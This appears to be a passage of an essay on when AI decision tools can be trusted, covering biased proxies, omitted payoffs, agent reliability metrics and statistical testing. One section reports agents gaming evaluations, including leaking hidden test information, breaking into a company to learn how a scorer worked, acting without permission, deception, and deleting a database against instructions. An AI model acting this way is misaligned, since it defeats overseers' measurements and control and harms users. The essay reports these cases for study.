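| Treatments compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The more options a system searches, the more it overrates its choice. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also affects buyers choosing an AI system. Suppose ten diagnostic systems are each right 80% of the time, and a hospital tests each on a separate set of 180 cases. Each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The hospital can get an unbiased estimate by testing the top-scoring system again on new cases.

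When all the options are equally good, errors in the estimates disappoint the hospital but don't lead it to a worse treatment. They do harm when some options are better understood than others. Suppose that, besides the ten treatments above, there is a familiar one with a true value of 0.5, which doctors know exactly. It is the best of the eleven, but the system will choose it only if all ten other estimates fall below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%. The other 97.5% of the time, the system recommends a worse treatment because too little is known about that treatment to estimate its value accurately, and the estimate came out too high.

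Statisticians correct for this by shrinking uncertain estimates. If the true values of new treatments vary around zero with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the best guess at a treatment's value is its estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). The ten new treatments don't differ from one another, so τ² is zero and the formula reduces all their estimates to zero. The system then picks the familiar treatment. In practice, someone has to know roughly how much such treatments usually differ, and the objective "choose the highest estimate" doesn't include this information.

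### Medical cost in place of medical need

Better estimates don't help if the proxy was biased before anyone optimised it. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

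American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The tool in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. The hospital where the researchers worked automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

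The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Judged by its stated objective, the tool treated the two groups alike. At the median score, for example, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

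The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the reasons, a tool that predicts cost perfectly will, on average, give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

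To measure the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Most accounts of the study quote the second figure, but a hospital wouldn't get that result by retraining the tool. To test retraining, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the *label*, the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict.

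| Label | Share of all costs that the top 3% incurred | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which is a loss for a health system that wants the programme to save money. All three labels look defensible, and the choice between them came before any learning began.

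The company that made the tool confirmed the bias using its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with illness. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to HealthExec.

The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. It would have been 29.2% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

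The new label is better than the old one, but it is still a proxy. An illness counts only if someone has diagnosed it, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the records probably still understate their need. Obermeyer and colleagues also point out that the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. A man with six well-managed illnesses may gain less from an extra nurse than a woman with two who is about to stop taking her insulin.

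### When an omitted payoff reverses the result

A proxy can also be accurate and unbiased but cover only part of the decision. Accounting for what it leaves out, known as omitted payoffs, can overturn a finding that an algorithm decides better than a judge. In an invented example, two defendants are awaiting trial and there is room to jail only one. If released, Adam has a 30% risk of missing court and a 1% risk of committing a violent crime, while Ben's risks are 20% and 10%. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates would jail Adam, but a judge who also worries about violence would jail Ben.

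A researcher who counts only missed court dates will conclude that the algorithm did better, because releasing Ben leads to 0.2 missed dates on average and releasing Adam leads to 0.3. If a violent crime is w times as bad as a missed court date, releasing Adam does 0.30 + 0.01w of harm and releasing Ben does 0.20 + 0.10w. The judge's choice to release Adam is therefore better whenever w is above about 1.1, and almost anyone would set it higher. The judge appears to predict badly because the researcher's measure leaves out violent crime, which she also takes into account.

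Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) argue in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the size of this problem depends on the decision. A judge deciding on bail is supposed to consider little beyond the risk that the defendant will flee or endanger the public. At sentencing, the judge must also weigh how much the defendant was to blame, whether he shows remorse, and what punishment people would consider just. A prediction of reoffending therefore covers most of the first decision and only part of the second, yet developers have built similar tools for both.

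Researchers can check for omitted payoffs by measuring other outcomes. In the bail study, the algorithm learned only to predict missed court dates, but Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the study, report that its choices also beat the judges' on re-arrest, violent crime and racial disparities. This is a strong result because an algorithm that does better on every outcome does better under any positive weights, so nobody has to choose w. If an algorithm does better on some outcomes and worse on others, researchers can still calculate the break-even weight, like the 1.1 above, and ask whether anyone would defend it.

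Another check is to look for choices that no reasonable set of payoffs could explain. Suppose a judge may care about a defendant's age and charge, but has reason to care about another fact, such as a record of missed court dates, only as a sign of risk. Among defendants of the same age facing the same charge, she should then release the safer ones. If she releases people who are clearly riskier than those she jails, her predictions are wrong whatever she values. The method depends on that assumption about what she may care about, and it has to allow for not knowing how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

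Neither check can account for payoffs that the data doesn't record. If a judge released a father so that he could look after his children, but the court's file doesn't mention them, her decision will look like a mistake no matter how many outcomes the researchers add. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that comprehensive comparisons on several outcomes were not yet standard practice in 2021, so many claims that an algorithm beats people have not passed even the first check.

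### Faulty tools or a faulty idea

"Against Predictive Optimization" (2023), by Angelina Wang and colleagues, rejects the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. These include tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. The paper raises seven objections, including that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that developers can rarely measure what they really care about, that the people in the training data often differ from the people the system is used on, and that social outcomes may be too unpredictable for high accuracy. Wang and her colleagues repeatedly find such problems in the systems they examine. They don't think developers can remove these problems by adjusting the design, so they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use such a system.

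Ludwig and Mullainathan had made the opposite case two years earlier. They agree that many tools in American courts were no more accurate than the judges or had no effect on outcomes, and that some were discriminatory. But they blame the way people built the tools rather than machine learning itself. In their view, developers picked the wrong outcome to predict, ignored missing data and forgot that a judge would make the final decision. Buyers couldn't tell good tools from bad ones, and no regulator required trials like those for new medicines. They call algorithms fragile because algorithms are so sensitive to design choices, but they also think an algorithm is easier to fix than a person.

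Their main example is a tool they helped build for New York City, which judges began using in November 2019. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Much of the overall rise came from the new thresholds, which the city set after estimating how many more people it could release without more of them missing court. But the racial gap in recommendations almost disappeared, and the risk scores now meant the same for both groups, which wasn't true of the old tool. In the judges' actual decisions, a gap of three percentage points in favour of White defendants reappeared.

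The economists have an interest in the answer because they built the New York tool and Mullainathan co-wrote the health-cost study. But that study supports them on the central point. The researchers examined the algorithm, found that the fault lay in the label, and removed most of the fault by changing the label.

But the repair depended on conditions that are often missing. The hospital already had a better measure than cost in its records, and the researchers had access to the tool's inputs, outputs and objective, which they describe as a rare opportunity. A bank or a court may have neither. Wang and her colleagues' argument is strongest where the decision depends on what an intervention would change. A health system can quickly relabel its data from cost to illness, but its records don't show how each patient would have fared both with the extra nurse and without her. It would have to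 run an experiment to find out. Ludwig and Mullainathan raise the same problem when they criticise developers for allocating social programmes by predicted risk rather than predicted benefit.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to assume about a tool before anyone has examined it. Given how many tools failed and how few had proper trials, Wang and her colleagues are right about who should bear the burden of proof. Their stronger claim, that better design can't meet that burden, doesn't fit the health-cost case.

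### Agents that exploit their tests

Unlike a risk tool, which only produces a number, an AI *agent* uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, so it may also be able to access the system that scores it. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR gives AI models software tasks to measure their "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. During the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR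 detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

The measurement depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
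| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

Each method has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with skill it didn't show. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. For someone deciding whether to delegate work, the usual method of counting cheating as failure is the most relevant, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to the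 person who asked for it. But it doesn't measure how the model would do on a task where cheating was impossible.

METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models. It also warns that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

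An agent can go well outside a test to learn how the test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A related problem led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It had planned to release the model in October for long tasks with little supervision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what work it had done. In internal tests, it sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it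 also tried to use external tools where that could be unsafe, and it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

The same model had improved on what Jain called "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions. Goodhart's law would lead us to expect this if training rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than asking first. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that explanation, because the press reports give no rates and don't describe the training. They do show that OpenAI, despite strong commercial reasons to release a more capable model, decided that the extra capability did not make up for the loss of control. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*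 reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

### Tools that advise and tools that act

A program that ranks emergency patients by risk can't open the file that contains the answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the agents' behaviour is no reason to think that such a program cheats. Its proxy can still be wrong, as medical cost was, and people can still manipulate its scores. For example, a clinic that knows how the score works might record more diagnoses to get its patients into a programme.

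A language model that writes recommendations for a doctor has more opportunity to exploit a measure, because raters may reward it for sounding confident. But it can influence the doctor only through what it writes, and she can check that against the patient's condition.

The evidence from agents becomes relevant when a hospital lets the same model book beds, order tests and update records. If its objective is to reduce readmissions, it could improve the hospital's figures by recording a returning patient as "under observation", which would keep her out of the count. METR's results make it unsafe to assume that an agent wouldn't do this, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would. METR's tasks came from software, where the model often has access to the tests, and a hospital would give different instructions.

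Keeping a second measure that the system doesn't optimise and can't alter helps with both kinds of tool. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost algorithm by comparing its scores with blood tests and diagnoses, which it wasn't trained to predict. In the hospital with the booking agent, a nurse could phone a random sample of discharged patients and ask how they were.

A second measure is useful only while models aren't trained on it. OpenAI avoids training its models on their written reasoning so that they have less incentive to hide their intentions there, and METR says this is one reason it could learn about GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. METR found the visible misconduct partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to avoid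 detection.

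## The difference between being able and being reliable

A system can have the right objective and a high average score and still fail too often, too badly or too unpredictably for a hospital to depend on it. The third premise in the argument for trust is that the system's failures are rare, foreseeable and limited enough for the stakes. A high average score can't establish this, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

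### One average, two systems

A language model's output is partly random, so it may complete a task at one attempt and fail at the next. Researchers describe this with two measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

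pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Pass@k measures in-principle capability. Pass^k measures consistency, which is one part of reliability.

Two systems that both succeed 90% of the time can fail in different ways. An erratic system has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, while a patchy system always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the other one.

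| | Erratic system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |
| Success on all eight attempts | 43% | 90% |

A hospital's choice between the two systems should depend on whether its doctors can find out where the patchy one fails. Running the erratic system three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 97.2%, but repetition doesn't improve the patchy system. If doctors discover that the patchy system always fails patients on blood thinners, they can decide those cases themselves and use it for everyone else. If they don't, those patients will get the wrong decision every time.

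Researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k by running each task N times and counting the successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k, which is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts among the N that contain at least one success. For example, five attempts make ten possible pairs. If a model succeeds in three of the five, nine pairs contain at least one success and three contain two, so the estimates are 0.9 for pass@2 and 0.3 for pass^2. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting only pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and for too often basing it on a single run.

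The two measures can differ greatly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks from business workflows.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.81% | 11.75% |

The last column slightly overstates reliability. GPT-5.2 completed 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, on all 20 attempts. The figure of 11.75% comes from raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.36 of a task.

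GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, ranked fifth for success on a single attempt, at 58.31%, but second for success on all 20 attempts, at 46.89%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%. If Astra had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so its success must be nearly certain on almost half the tasks. At least three of the four models that beat it on single attempts were less reliable over 20 attempts, yet a buyer who compared only single attempts would have ranked them above Astra.

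Pass@k is the relevant figure when someone can easily check each attempt and discard the failures. A programmer can let a coding agent try ten times and keep the version that works, but a physician deciding whether to send home the woman who fell gets only one attempt. Pass^k is closer to what that decision requires, though it is a harsh standard if k is large. A system with a 99% chance of success on each attempt gets through 100 attempts without a failure only 37% of the time, and few doctors could do better. Dawes's comparisons suggested that human experts are inconsistent too, so inconsistency counts against an AI system only to the extent that it exceeds that of the people it would replace. Benchmarks for AI agents rarely measure people in the same way.

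### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other industries define dependable equipment, and turned their practices into twelve metrics for AI agents. They presented the paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
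|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure; types of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faulty tools; changed data formats; rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show whether it has succeeded? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks rules; how severe the violations are |

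The metric for success or failure, *outcome consistency*, is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic system scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. The patchy system scores 1. With only a few attempts per task, the metric runs high, because chance makes some streaks look like consistency. At five attempts, an agent that tossed a coin for every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

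Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a simulated airline, where it can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the format of dates and other data, and made a fifth of the calls to software tools fail.

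Outcome consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to take similar types of action across attempts, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem.

Most agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but some did much worse when the same request was worded differently. One test reworded a plain flight-booking request to be chattier, with the customer mentioning that they aren't a morning person. Most of the leading models coped with such changes on τ-bench, but several models' scores fell sharply on GAIA, perhaps because a small misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search. Hospital referral letters have no standard wording, so sensitivity to wording would matter more there than trouble with broken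 tools.

The study found better results on severe errors, which were rare. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor or moderate. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, the study's scoring doesn't fully reflect how much severe violations matter. It gives a task a weight of 0.25 if its worst violation is minor and 1 if it is severe, so four slightly wrong refunds count as much as one destroyed database. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit did delete a live database, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues recognise the problem and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare disasters.

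### Knowing which answers are wrong

People can foresee a system's failures only if they can tell which of its answers to doubt, and the most convenient guide is the system's own stated confidence. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating how often the success had the higher confidence. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

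A hospital needs an AI system whose stated confidence is well calibrated and also helps doctors identify likely errors. Suppose a system gives recommendations for 100 patients and 90 are right. If it states 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't tell which ten to check. If it instead states 99% for 80 patients and 54% for the other 20, and both figures are accurate, it is right just as often and just as well calibrated. But the doctor can now check the 20 doubtful cases and expect to find about nine of the ten errors. She can't expect to find them all, because an error made at 99% confidence looks like every other answer given at that level.

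Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They chose this simple method because ordinary users of commercial models can't see the models' internal probabilities. Older models were often badly overconfident, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were clearly better calibrated. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was somewhat underconfident. On τ-bench, though, overconfidence remained severe, and only the newer Claude models had improved, though modestly.

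Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, improved less. On GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Those models could estimate roughly how often they fail, but not which answers were wrong. On τ-bench, newer models did better than older ones, but setting aside the least confident answers did not raise accuracy for most models. Low confidence was a modestly useful sign of error only in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. With most of these models, an airline would have gained almost nothing by sending low-confidence cases to a human agent.

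A confident mistake can harm someone who has no way of checking it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer flying to a family funeral that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and nothing in its answer suggested that it might be wrong. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline then refused him a refund because its policy didn't allow one. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

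### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Over the 24 months of models in the Princeton study, calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination improved little. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose on both.

Two equally accurate models can differ in ways that matter, because one may fail on an identifiable set of tasks and the other on a different set each time. Perfect accuracy would remove this difference, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep moving to harder ones.

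An agent with high average accuracy must also be consistent on the tasks in the test. If its average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, so consistency could be almost anything, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are, though, and the agent may be less accurate when someone rewords the instructions.

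Newer results also give the optimist some support. The Princeton study found that reliability lagged behind accuracy, but the newest models it tested came out before GPT-6 Astra. On the 507 business tasks, single-attempt success rose 12 percentage points between GPT-5.2 and Astra, from 46.28% to 58.31%, while the estimated rate of success on all 20 attempts rose 35 points, so most of the progress on that benchmark was in reliability. The pattern does not seem to be universal. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, reports that models' scores fall by a factor of two to three when they must complete a task on all three attempts rather than at least one.

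The Princeton study's limitations also make its trend less certain than its definitions. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. The researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark, and another might have produced a different profile. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge violations. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

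### Half the time and four times in five

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the effect of demanding more reliability shows up as time. Using more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's probability of success to the time a skilled person needs. The 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. (These are measures of difficulty. They don't mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours.)

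Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore means settling for tasks about a fifth as long. The type of curve METR uses implies that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. If that holds, extending the curve through the two figures for Mythos Preview to 99% success gives tasks of about four minutes. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how sharply task length falls as the required success rate rises. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR also warns that its suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and it found with GPT-5.6 Sol that cheating can distort the figures further.

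The trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach 16 hours about nine or ten months after the 50% horizon did. Until then, how a buyer can use a model with a long 50% horizon depends on whether it fails on the same tasks every time. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks around that length, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with some failures but not others.

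In November 2026 METR extended its measurements with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

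Results from real workplaces are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from the same month, estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, though two of them had the top scores on its index of general capability.

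In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon for real work, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes 80% of the time. He puts it at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how researchers time people. METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on, and an employee who knows it might need only a tenth of the time. If that explains a factor of ten, a gap of three to four times remains. The benchmark horizons Naam uses are themselves extrapolated from a general index, so the exact ratios are less certain than the finding that benchmark horizons are longer. All these figures come from software and AI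 research, so they don't show how long a clinical task an agent could complete in a hospital.

### When many decisions share one mistake

Reliability on a single task doesn't settle how failures add up across a country. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of a wrong decision. If 1,000 doctors err independently, there will be about 100 mistakes, and the number will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. If every hospital uses the same model and a single flaw, with a 10% chance of being present, affects everyone, there will be either no mistakes or 1,000. The expected number is 100 in both cases. In general, with n decisions, an error rate e and a correlation ρ between any two errors, the variance in the number of mistakes is

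n e (1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A correlation of just 0.05 makes the typical swing in this example seven times as wide.

When doctors make different mistakes, a patient misjudged by one can benefit from a second opinion from another. She gains much less from a second opinion if both hospitals use the same AI model. But a shared mistake is easier to notice once it has harmed enough people, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once.

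Using several models would help if they made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency is stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the remaining errors seem to become more alike as models improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If two models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and the only questions they both miss are 6 on which they give the same wrong answer, the score is 6 out of 14, or 43%.

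A second opinion from another AI model is less useful when models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on 99.6% of questions.

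However, shared answers are not always errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong on *MMLU-Pro*, a test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, but for six of them the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. People's errors aren't independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and writers of multiple-choice tests choose wrong options that will tempt many candidates. But the false alarm rates of the Chinese doctors who assessed pregnancies varied enormously, and copies of one model following the same instructions would differ far less.

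### Reliably wrong

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals the user didn't intend. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Some models in their study were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found this pattern in agents that carry out an analysis in several stages and must decide at certain points whether to go ahead, change course or stop. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times. On tasks where they should have changed course, 11 of the agents had no task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. The failures recurred when the agents tried again. By contrast, on tasks where it should have stopped, GPT-6 Astra succeeded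 on all three attempts at every task it got right at least once. A hospital that tested an agent only on cases where it should go ahead or stop would not discover that it fails to send unusual patients to a specialist.

The emergency department's system, whose faulty objective counted only missed illness, could pass every test of reliability. It would recommend admitting the woman with a 4% risk every time, however the physician worded the referral, and its risk estimates could be perfectly calibrated.

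## How much testing would justify trust

The fourth premise of the argument for trust is that test results hold for the cases a system handles in use. Whether they do depends on how many cases the test included and how closely they resembled the real ones. Even if they resembled them perfectly, a test with no failures rules out less than people tend to assume.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance of no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

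(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This means that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

If a hospital tries its admission system on 300 patients and finds no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a department that sees 20,000 such patients a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 dangerous mistakes. If the trial had found one dangerous mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

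The bound is much weaker for the mistake doctors fear most, which is missing a serious hidden illness. Suppose only 15 of the 300 patients had such an illness, and the system caught all 15. Only those 15 cases test whether the system misses serious illness, so it could still be missing up to 18% of patients who have one.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on the alternative. If physicians make a dangerous mistake with 3% of patients, 300 clean cases are enough to show that the system does better. If they make one with 0.1% of patients, the hospital would need 3,000 clean cases to show that the system is no worse.

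Testing for the rarest failures would take impossibly long. American aviation regulators use a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as an example of how safety-critical industries limit the worst outcomes. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

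Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993) why testing alone can't establish reliability at this level. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Littlewood and Strigini argued that a program that has worked for a year has only an even chance of working for another. They also considered other kinds of evidence. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix faults, but the improvement slows and a fix can introduce a new fault. They can have separate teams write versions of the same program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood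 and Strigini concluded that none of this evidence could support a claim anywhere near one failure in a billion hours for complex software.

### Road deaths

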